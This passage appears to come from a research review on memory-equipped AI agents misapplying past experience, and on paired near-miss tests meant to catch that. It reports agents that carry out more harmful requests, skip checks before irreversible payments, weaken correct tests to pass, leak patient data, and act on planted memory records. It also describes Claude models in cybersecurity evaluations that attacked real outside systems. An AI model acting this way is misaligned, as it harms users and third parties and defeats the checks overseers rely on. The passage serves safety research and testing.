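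Of the three, domain-mismatched anchoring is closest to a false analogy. In the maze example, the advice was sound and relevant, but the agent misread it. Kim and colleagues do not report how common each kind is. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next without any change in its memory.

More careful selection did not solve the problem. On three of the benchmarks, the agent scored 58.4% without memory and 63.0% with the three insights that had the highest cosine similarity. It scored 59.8% when a language model instead picked the three most helpful insights from the top 20, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the retrieved insights to suit the task. The researchers suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know later.

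### A control direction that changed between levels

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, the October 2026 study that includes the game with mirrored controls, shows how an agent can carry over a false assumption even if it discards most of its old work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. The study treats every level as a new task because the layout, objects and winning condition can all change.

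The agent's memory consists of the scripts and notes it writes, and it can also search a complete log of its past actions. The researchers could therefore trace each assumption from the level where it first appeared to the level where the agent corrected or dropped it. They examined seven runs, three of which used the model Opus 5.

In the mirrored game, all three Opus 5 runs reused the direction from level 4 in level 5, where it was reversed. The mistake could not have been detected from the log in advance, because the direction had been right on every recorded level 4 move.

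The runs differed in how the agent repaired its script. In one run, it kept the direction as a fixed value and edited that value on level 5. The direction changed back on level 6, so the agent failed again and had to restore the original value. In the other two runs, the agent had made the direction a parameter set each time the script ran, so on level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

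The parameter works because it separates what is true of the whole game from what is true of one level. The script still contains the rules for how the markers move, but it no longer assumes a direction. Like one of Davies and Russell's determination rules, the script leaves the direction to be looked up. The agents did not make this distinction in their written notes. They listed the current direction as a fact under each level and never recorded that it needed checking on the next one.

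Agents seldom ran an old script on a new level. In the seven runs, only 33 of the 630 calls from one script to another were to a script from an earlier level. The agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change of level, and usually retyped the general rules into new ones. The old direction carried over because they retyped it too. Runs with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, contained similar errors. In one game, its script for level 2 took the step size as a parameter, but its script for level 3 fixed it again.

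The mistake did little harm to Opus 5's results. Its three runs cleared between 179 and 183 of the 183 levels, and scored from 96.9% to 99.95% on a measure that compares the number of actions with a person's. The run in which it got the direction wrong twice had the highest score, though the runs also differed in their settings. In these games, a wrong move wastes an action, but the agent can immediately see from it which move is right. The reversal occurred in a single game, and the study had no run without memory, so it cannot show whether an agent that started each level afresh would have done better overall.

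Strong models also make this kind of mistake outside games. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that leading models applied remembered instructions well beyond the situations in which users had given them.

### Average gains and hidden losses

Only two of the four main studies compare agents with and without memory. In Li and colleagues' tests, memory with working commands raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 7.5 points on ALFWorld and 12.8 on ScienceWorld, while memory with outdated commands lowered it by 52 points. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every memory format improved the overall score, though trajectories and workflows lowered scores on some benchmarks. Memory is therefore useful on average when its contents are still valid, but a bad match can lower a score by far more than a good match raises it.

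Averages over many kinds of task can also hide large losses on one of them. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four memory methods on tasks from ten environments, including household games, web searches and data analysis. With DeepSeek-V3.2-exp, the agent averaged 41.1% without memory, and three of the four methods raised this average, the best to 48.0%. On web browsing, however, the agent scored 48.1% without memory and between 32.8% and 34.3% with the four methods. The method with the best overall average lowered the browsing score by about 14 points.

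The same memory system can improve an agent's performance on ordinary tasks and make it easier to mislead. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested this with cues that often accompany the right action but aren't what makes it right. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent given a heating task retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is the correct action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a memory mentions one, even if the task isn't to heat something.

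A memory system called A-Mem raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. On tasks designed to trigger false cues of this kind, it also raised the agent's reliance on them from 10.6% to 39.5%. A second system, AriGraph, reached 86.2% accuracy and 52.7% reliance. Some of the increase in reliance is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory cannot follow a cue that appears only in memory. But the paper's explanation applies to any system that retrieves by association, since the same search finds both useful and misleading records.

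Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many bad matches an agent can tolerate. Outdated trajectories lower the smaller Qwen model's performance by 52.3 points, while fresh ones raise it by 7.5. If every task draws on one or the other, memory improves the average only when fewer than 7.5/59.8, or about one in eight, of the tasks draw on outdated trajectories. This estimate treats all failed tasks as equally harmful.

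## Can misplaced reuse make an agent unsafe or open to attack?

Memories of harmless, successful work can make an agent less safe. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents with such memories carried out harmful requests more often and skipped safety checks before irreversible actions. Outsiders can also exploit retrieval by similarity if they get misleading records into an agent's memory.

A failed attempt often does little damage. When an agent copies an outdated command, the program rejects it and the agent sees an error. A wrong action copied from a past success is more dangerous because it tends to run without errors. The agent then produces the wrong result and may store the attempt as another success. Because these mistakes do more harm than failed attempts, false matches have to be rarer for reuse to be worthwhile.

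### Refunds that customers had not requested

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with agents for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 cases, each with a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one example, a service agent has learned to associate refunds with high ratings and offers one to a customer who hasn't asked for it. In another, a medical agent reassures a user with a gunshot wound and suggests deep breaths.

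Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With them, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The comparison shows that the histories caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the histories, so the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often such patterns arise in ordinary work.

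In a longer simulation, a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated its own memory over 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That one highly rated refund may have been enough to change its behaviour, although with only ten requests per test, a single response moved the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points. Deleting the record of the refund and repeating the run would show whether it caused the collapse.

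These refunds rest on a false analogy. Two customers may make similar complaints, but a high rating from the first does not mean the second is owed money.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Shao and colleagues also found that a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after it had learned from ordinary work. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on a set of real software repairs and summarised what it had learned as strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share it successfully completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, a quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successes, so the 45-point fall in refusals overstates the increase in harmful programs completed. The researchers compared refusals only before and after learning,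 so the results cannot show how refusals change as a memory grows.

The strategies made the prompt longer, which might have weakened the agent's caution regardless of their content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. They let agents build up memories from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful requests from a benchmark called BrowserART. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each agent carried out:

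| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Longer prompt, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer prompt alone had little effect, so most of the increase must come from the content of the memories. They recorded how to complete tasks but gave the agents little guidance on when to refuse one. In a separate test with GPT-4o, retrieving more of these memories at a time led to more unsafe behaviour, although each memory was harmless.

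Zhao and colleagues then read the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some involved a step that was harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something in a house. These cases come closest to false analogies. Others involved generic routines, such as opening something and placing an object inside.

A third group of changes, 18% to 39% of those in household tasks depending on the model, is less worrying. These occurred mainly because the memory showed the agent how to format its output. Without the memory, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful request for technical reasons, so its earlier score made it look more cautious than it was.

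### Permissions and repairs applied too widely

Newer models have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues had Claude models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent recorded this in a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

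Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With the notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The agents even skipped checks they could have run without disturbing the user.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can misapply a user's permission. The agent's note about the permission may cover situations that the permission does not. Even if the note covers exactly the same situations as the permission, the agent may still act on it in a situation outside them. A model that rated 599 notes classed 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction. But better notes would not remove the problem, because agents that saw the original conversation instead of a note still acted unsafely 10% to 60% of the time.

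Surface similarity explains little of this result. All the chores involved coding, yet the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. The researchers also loaded the notes automatically, without searching for relevant ones. The agents seem to have learned an overly general rule rather than mistaken a payment run for a file clean-up.

Another of their experiments is much closer to a near-miss pair. An agent first repaired software with correct code but an outdated test, so the right solution was to change the test. It then faced a similar failure in which the test was correct and the code was broken. In one case, the code gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The agent could not edit the code in either situation, so it should have left the second test alone and reported the problem. Notes from the first kind of repair led agents to weaken correct tests, which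 hid the security flaw.

On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, the same notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the increase was larger for stronger models, so greater capability did not reliably protect against the error.

### More memory, more violations

An agent may commit more violations over time because its users send it more sensitive requests. To separate this from the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave office assistants the same 40 requests at intervals as their memories grew. They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content came from a retrieved record.

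In one of their examples, a medical assistant has notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When a second patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes private details in its reply. The shared diagnosis creates a false analogy that makes the notes look relevant to the second patient.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violations generally increased as the agents' memory grew. With several memory systems, the rate reached 30% to 50%, while a system that favoured recent records often stayed between 10% and 20%. The main test used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these figures do not estimate how often violations would occur in normal use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not remove the trend, so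 the accumulated content mattered more than the order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work with files and commands on a user's computer, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had its own note describing a routine that could expose passwords or other credentials. As the researchers added unrelated, harmless memories, violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's highest violation rates were 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, which is only two and six of the 20 tasks. The risky note was present throughout and the added memories were unrelated, so more similar-looking records can't explain the increase. The researchers suggest that the extra memory diluted the agents' attention to safety and made handling credentials seem routine.

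### Planted memories

In all these experiments, the agents did harm without any attacker. An attacker can cause similar behaviour by planting a record in the agent's memory that resembles common tasks and presents an unsafe action as a past success. The agent then retrieves the record when later users make ordinary requests, and the attacker does not have to be present. This is more dangerous because agents tend to copy records that resemble the current task.

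In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) measured how often an agent retrieved such records. Their data-analysis agent, which used GPT-4o, had a memory of 100 records that described sound practice and 10 planted records that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were planted, although planted records made up 9% of the memory.

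The paper describes the agent as adopting unsafe patterns, but its main figure measures the agent's exposure to them, not how often the agent acted on them. Srivastava and He wrote the planted records and the test requests themselves, so the proportion could be very different in a larger, more varied memory. They assume that the attacker knows which documents the agent will read and that the agent does not track where its records came from.

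They propose two defences but tested neither. In the first, the agent digitally signs each record after it completes a task and the environment confirms the result. When it later searches its memory, it discards records without a valid signature. An outsider without the signing key cannot forge a signature.

The second defence ranks records by both similarity and risk:

score = α × similarity − β × risk

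Risk is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the stored plan is to break the agent's safety rules. α and β set the weight of each term. If both weights are 1, a planted record with a similarity of 0.9 and a risk of 0.7 scores 0.2, below a harmless record with a similarity of 0.5. The agent also rejects any record whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

Neither defence would reliably stop a false analogy that the agent created itself. The service agent's refund record would have a valid signature, because the agent did grant the refund and receive a high rating. The record might also pass the risk check, because that check covers only the stored plan, not the new task, and a refund is not inherently unsafe.

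### Real systems treated as part of an exercise

In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

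The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models differed in how they described the systems they attacked:

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulated internet |
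| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and changed a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine | Part of the exercise, but not simulated |

The Mythos 5 incident has some features of a false analogy. An attack on a practice target and an attack on a real company can involve the same commands, but only the first is acceptable. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

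Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence it discounted. Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1%. The context therefore seems to have affected how it read the evidence, as one would expect if it were treating the situation as a familiar exercise.

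But the model had been told it was in a simulation, so it did not have to infer this from resemblance alone. The prompt was wrong about the internet connection, and a model with no experience of similar exercises might also have accepted it. The model's mistake was in how it handled the evidence that followed.

A false analogy also cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 continued when the evidence that the internet was real became stronger. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model committed to publishing the package, and added more signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took the next step about 45% of the time, much as before. If the mistaken belief had been the only cause, correcting it should have changed the model's behaviour. The model abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly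 that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The model's own recent actions may have contributed. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This "momentum effect" involves continuing the current task rather than reusing an old solution.

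Some models also had no clear or working way to end the task. The research model's target had shut down, and the Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a clear option to end the task, the model ended it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

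Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as it progressed, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on appropriate boundaries, including tasks where it should accept failure, reasoned with less bias. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that training can reduce the problem, but not that familiarity with simulated exercises caused it. To test that, researchers would need to compare models that differed only in how many such exercises their training included.

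Opus 4.7 made a more obvious false match, although it matched two companies rather than two tasks. It found a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target and wrongly treated it as a permitted target, partly because the company's website was reachable from the exercise network. In replays, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, since the model had already identified the company as real. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing or other reading of data, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

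## Which tests would reveal a false analogy before release?

A tester can expose false analogies by running an agent with and without its past experience on pairs of tasks that look almost the same but need different actions. An ordinary benchmark score is a poor substitute because it combines tasks where reuse helped with tasks where it did harm. An agent that passes several hundred tests without error may still make rare errors, and the result applies only to the agent and memory tested.

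### The paired test

For a language agent with a memory, the procedure is:

1. The tester saves a copy of the agent and its memory, and stops the copy from storing anything new, so that one test cannot affect the next.
2. The agent attempts each task twice from the same starting point, once with its memory and once without it. The second attempt is the no-reuse baseline.
3. The tester sorts the tasks by result. A task that the agent solves only with memory is a rescue, and one that it solves only without memory is a harm. The rest have the same result both times.
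4. The tester does the same with a near-miss partner for each task.
5. The tester groups the results by how similar the best-matching record was to the task.
6. The tester rebuilds the memory from the same past tasks in other orders and repeats the comparison.

A reinforcement learner stores its experience in its weights, so its baseline is a fresh copy that learns each task from scratch. The test takes much more compute because of this extra training.

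In the following invented example, an agent attempts 100 ordinary tasks, for which its memory contains a good precedent, and 100 near misses:

| Result | Ordinary tasks | Near misses | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved both times | 70 | 62 | 132 |
| Solved only with memory (rescue) | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Solved only without memory (harm) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Failed both times | 16 | 28 | 44 |

Memory raises the overall score from 71% to 73% but lowers the score on near misses from 71% to 63%. It can only harm results on tasks the agent solves without memory, so the most useful harm rate is the share of those tasks that the agent fails with memory. That rate is 9 out of 71 (13%) on the near misses and 1 out of 71 (1.4%) on the ordinary tasks.

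The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between harms and rescues. It ignores tasks with the same result both times. If memory made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to be a harm or a rescue, like the toss of a coin. If there are n such tasks and the rarer kind accounts for m of them, then

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. For the near misses, n is 10 and m is 1, so p is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 50 tests. For all 200 tasks together, n is 24, m is 10 and p is 0.54, so a tester who looked only at the combined counts would see no sign of a problem. The same test gives a p-value of 0.0006 for the 38 harms and 13 rescues that Li and colleagues counted with gpt-5.4-mini.

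A single harm does not prove that memory caused it, because language agents vary from one attempt to the next. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, with or without memory, then comparing one run with memory to one without will show an apparent harm in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1) and an apparent rescue just as often. The tester can measure this noise by running the baseline twice and counting how many results change. Repeating each task several times then shows where memory reliably causes failures. Those cases are worth reading for causes, as Kim and colleagues did with their coding agents.

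### How many clean tests are enough?

If an agent's true harm rate is r, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a single harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest harm rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests show no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean tests, the harm rate could still be about 10%. A tester needs about 300 clean tests to lower the limit to 1%, or about 470 tests if one shows harm.

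Small sets of tests prove little. Zhu and colleagues report that their memory system retrieved the right warning in all three of their trap tasks, in which an old procedure leads towards the opposite goal. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The agent with the file-deleting script needed a false-match rate below about 1 in 300 to save time on average. Showing a rate that low would take about 900 tests without a false match.

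Only tasks that the agent can solve alone count towards these totals. If it can solve 71% of the candidate tasks alone, 300 useful tests require about 420 candidates. The tests must also be independent, because 300 puzzles that vary ten basic ideas are closer to ten tests than to 300.

The limit also applies only to the kind of task in the test, so to predict the damage in real work, the tester needs to estimate how common near misses are there. If 1 task in 50 is a near miss, a harm rate of 13% on near misses spoils about 1 in 400 of the tasks that the agent could have solved alone.

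### Building near-miss pairs

A near miss should differ from a past task in one respect that changes the right action. Testers can create one in at least four ways:

| Change | Past task | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the goal | Heat the egg | Cool the egg |
| Change one rule | Customers have 30 days to claim a refund | Customers have 14 days |
| Change the command format | The game accepts "put mug in cupboard" | The game accepts only "move mug to cupboard" |
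| Remove a precondition | Delete old files that have a backup | The backup is missing |

Researchers who test language models call groups of minimally edited examples contrast sets, and benchmarks of altered puzzles and mathematics problems work similarly. The changed detail must be visible, or easy to discover, before the agent commits to a solution. Otherwise the agent can't distinguish the original task from the edited one, and no agent could reliably pass both.

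*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) used 60 pairs of this kind. In the paper's example, an agent has learned from a failed database query that a request for people aged "at least 18" needs the condition "≥ 18" instead of "> 18". The look-alike request asks for people "strictly above" 18, so applying the old correction would turn a right answer into a wrong one. An agent with ReasoningBank, a memory of general strategies, had a harmful-use rate of 27.6% on the look-alike tasks. The COUNTERMEM system, which stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies, had a rate of 11.8%. Without those conditions, its rate rose to 34.2%.

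They also ran a control that offered valid corrections at the wrong decisions. About four-fifths of the changes caused by these shuffled records were harmful, compared with about a tenth when the records matched the decision. A correction could therefore pass every check on its original task and still cause harm when applied to a different decision.

Writing hundreds of near misses by hand is slow, but a language model can do much of the writing. *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to make the smallest edit to a situation that would stop a retrieved record from applying. In a household game, one record advises the agent to search open surfaces if the cupboards and drawers contain no mug, and the edit puts a mug in an empty drawer. In a simulated shop, another record advises buying an item that meets all the requirements, and the edit raises the price from $19.99 to $59.99,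 above the $50 limit.

The MemHarness agent reviews each record before acting, and can pass it on unchanged, adapt it or reject it. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs in each environment:

| Situation | Unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, record applies | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| Household, edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| Shop, record applies | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
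| Shop, edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

In the household game, the agent still passed on more than a third of the records unchanged after the edit. In the shop, it rejected 79% of unsuitable records but also 72% of suitable ones. A tester needs both the suitable and the unsuitable case in each pair, because an agent that never reused anything would show no harm on any near miss. These figures cover only the agent's review of the records, not what it did next, and some of the records it adapted may have been good advice. They also depend on GPT-5.1's edits actually invalidating the records.

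Testers also have to run the no-reuse baseline on the altered task. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) let agents build up memories in one version of a task and then changed its rules. In the online shop WebShop, an agent with a basic memory succeeded in 85% of rounds before the change and in none after it. The agent without memory succeeded in only 5% of rounds on the changed version, so the change mainly removed the benefit of memory rather than causing severe negative transfer. In another test, a hidden rule changed while the shop looked the same. The agent without memory scored 87.5 and the one with memory scored 75, so old experience did appear to hurt performance.

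### Tests without a known right answer

When testers do not know the right action for a task, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to two related tasks are consistent. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a). Testers have applied this method to driving software by changing the weather in an image and looking for inconsistent behaviour.

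*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learners by stating relations between states and actions. In the corridors, a new wall colour should leave the agent's direction unchanged, while mirroring the whole corridor, including the sign over the exit, should reverse it. An agent that goes left in both mirror images must be wrong in one of them, and the tester can detect this without knowing which. An agent that always walked away from the sign would satisfy both relations, so passing does not prove that an agent is right.

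### Similarity scores and task order

Grouping harms by similarity score shows whether a stricter threshold would help. If most harms come from weak matches, raising the threshold would prevent them. If most come from the strongest matches, raising it would discard useful records and keep the harmful ones.

Results from Pu and colleagues suggest that the second pattern can occur. Their agent retrieved guidance on 91.5% of the look-alike tasks but only 76.9% of ordinary new tasks in the original environment. ReasoningBank showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 88.2% against 82.4%. Retrieval was therefore most frequent where the familiar correction was wrong, but the figures count any retrieved guidance, some of which may have been sound.

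The order in which an agent learned its past tasks also matters. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the agent with the best average in one order had the worst in the other. Each order had only three runs, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking.

In a more controlled experiment, eight agents each attempted a test task three times, with five other tasks between attempts. Every agent improved after five tasks that the researchers had identified as helpful. After five harmful ones, four agents got worse, and a simple retrieval agent lost 14.7 percentage points. Five agents lost part of their earlier gain when harmful tasks followed helpful ones, and seven recovered when the helpful tasks came last. A tester who can run only a few task orders should therefore include one that puts the harmful tasks last.

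Two benchmarks provide misleading histories for testing agents. *MemForm* (2026) includes misleading histories made up of real successes. In one kind of test, the misleading history has as many records as the clean one, but its successes come from situations where the action was right, unlike in the new task. In another, both histories contain the same records in a different order. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests memories that could lead to unsafe advice. For example, an agent may underestimate the risk of highly leveraged investments if its records describe the gains and leave out the losses. Testers can do the same with their own agents by deleting the failures from a memory and checking whether the agent's advice changes.

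### Predicting harmful pairs before a full test

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks, so testers need a cheap way to find the ones most likely to cause harm. A transferability estimate predicts how much one task will help or hurt another before any long training. Yang and colleagues estimated it by showing a language model one solved task as a worked example:

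gain from i to j = score on task j with task i as an example − score on task j alone

Unlike cosine similarity, this estimate depends on which task comes first. The researchers calculated it for every ordered pair within a set of 120 coding tasks and within a set of 120 tool-use tasks. Three models each voted on whether a pair was helpful, neutral or harmful, and at least two agreed on 86% of the coding pairs and 84% of the tool-use pairs. These rates are only slightly above the 78% expected if the models chose among the three options at random.

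A second check is more convincing. When the researchers put 3 to 12 supposedly helpful coding tasks in the prompt, scores rose by 9 to 14 points on average, while supposedly harmful tasks lowered them by 10 to 16. They ran this check with only one of the three models that had voted, so the estimates may work less well for other models. The estimates were also less informative for tool use, where three of the eight agents did no worse after mostly harmful histories than after mostly helpful ones. The method also requires many runs, with 120 tasks taking 214,200 at five runs per pair on each of three models.

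An earlier benchmark also began with a search for harmful pairs of tasks. In *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning*, Wu, Jiang and Lian (2024) introduced SHLPT, a method for prompt tuning, which leaves a language model's weights fixed and learns a short string of numbers to put before its input. They trained on one task starting from the numbers learned on another, and recorded which pairs did worse than training from scratch. For instance, starting from a task of sorting questions by topic lowered accuracy on a logical inference task from 78.7% to 73.3%. They then arranged tasks into three sequences in which earlier tasks harmed later ones.

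On these sequences, learning every task separately gave an average score of 78.0, compared with 75.5 to 77.5 for the three rival prompt methods that shared knowledge between tasks. SHLPT scored 78.7, only slightly above separate learning. The benchmark consists of dissimilar tasks, so it tests negative transfer in general and provides little evidence about false analogies. SHLPT also did not have to tell similar tasks from dissimilar ones, because its similarity scores add up to 1 and the researchers set the threshold for this benchmark at 1.5, so no earlier task could count as similar.

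Off-policy evaluation is another way to avoid running every test. It estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one, which is useful when a live trial would be dangerous. In the simplest version, each recorded reward gets the weight

probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it

Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of going right in a corridor. In 1,000 recorded attempts, it went right 100 times, finding the exit each time, and never found it by going left. A policy that goes right 80% of the time is eight times as likely to make that choice, so each success gets a weight of 8, and the policy's estimated success rate is 800/1,000, or 80%. If the old agent had always gone left, the records would contain no successes to reweight. Agents that reuse old solutions too readily often leave this gap because they seldom try the alternative.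 Long tasks are also a problem because the weights multiply at each step, so ten steps with a weight of 2 give a single attempt a weight of 1,024.

### Checking memories against the environment

A tester can also check the memory's records against the environment. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a second agent, the curator, which reviews each finished task and proposes a record. Before saving the record, the curator can run read-only queries to check whether its claim is true, holds for other data and is still current. One record included an instruction to use a database table that had since been renamed, and the curator updated the name.

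The test used 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without notice after the 20th. GPT-5.4 answered 39% correctly without memory, 70% with an ordinary memory and 73% with a memory that the curator had checked. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two were ±16 and ±5 points, so it is unclear whether checking improved accuracy, although results varied less between runs with the checked memory. Checking also reduced the number of queries per question from 5.6 to 4.7, not counting the curator's own.

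This kind of check finds false and outdated records, but a true record can still support a false analogy. For example, the record "The exit in the tenth corridor is on the left" would pass any inspection of that corridor. The curator could disprove the broader claim that exits are always on the left only by inspecting a corridor where the exit is elsewhere.

GLOVE, the method from Yin and Du, checks records during use. When an action has an outcome that was rare in past records of the same situation, the agent repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new results. If there are K possible outcomes, the number of repeats that guarantees a good estimate is

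α ≥ 2 × [K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε²

where ε is the total error allowed across the outcome probabilities and δ is the chance of exceeding it. One repeat is enough if the action always has the same result. With two possible outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula requires 220. The check begins only after the agent has acted on the old record at least once, so it belongs in a simulator or in tasks where the first mistake does little damage.

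### What the tests miss and when to repeat them

All these tests depend on someone guessing which differences matter. A tester who varies goals, prices and command names will miss errors that appear when the currency changes. Testers can find new variations by studying real failures and near failures, but no set of tests can cover every variation. An agent may also recognise a test and check its memories more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Testers can make this less likely by basing near-miss tasks on records of real work and mixing them with ordinary tasks.

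An agent that keeps learning after release soon differs from the one that was tested. In the PATH-Bench experiment, just five new tasks noticeably changed performance. Pu and colleagues tested ReasoningBank's memory after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 past tasks. Its score on new tasks first rose and then fell, so a good early result would not have predicted the decline.

The tester should repeat the paired test on a copy of the agent each time the agent has added a set number of records, and after any change to its model, tools or search method. If the agent's weights are fixed, the tester can rerun only the tests for which the search now returns different records, because the prompts for the other tests haven't changed. Each round also needs some new near misses based on the latest records and the ones the agent retrieves most often.

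Retesting should also cover solutions that the agent has stopped using. In one of Yin and Du's experiments, an agent in a grid game learned that stepping down led into a hole. The map then changed and the step became safe, but the agent did not try it once in 381 moves, so its record stayed wrong. A tester could have found the mistake by forcing the move in a copy of the game.

Between tests, the operator can withhold memory on a small random share of low-risk tasks and compare success rates with and without it. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks, withholding memory on 5% of them gives the operator 500 baseline results. With a success rate of about 71%, the operator could estimate the baseline to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a large drop in the value of memory, but far too imprecise to detect a harm that affects 1 task in 400.

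## Which safeguards reduce harmful reuse, and what do they cost?

The most promising safeguards check whether the goal and conditions of an old task match those of the new one, because a false analogy can pass almost any test of overall similarity. Every safeguard takes extra time, discards some useful experience, or both. At the extreme, Reset and Distill prevents all reuse while an agent learns a task.

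### Warnings about opposite procedures

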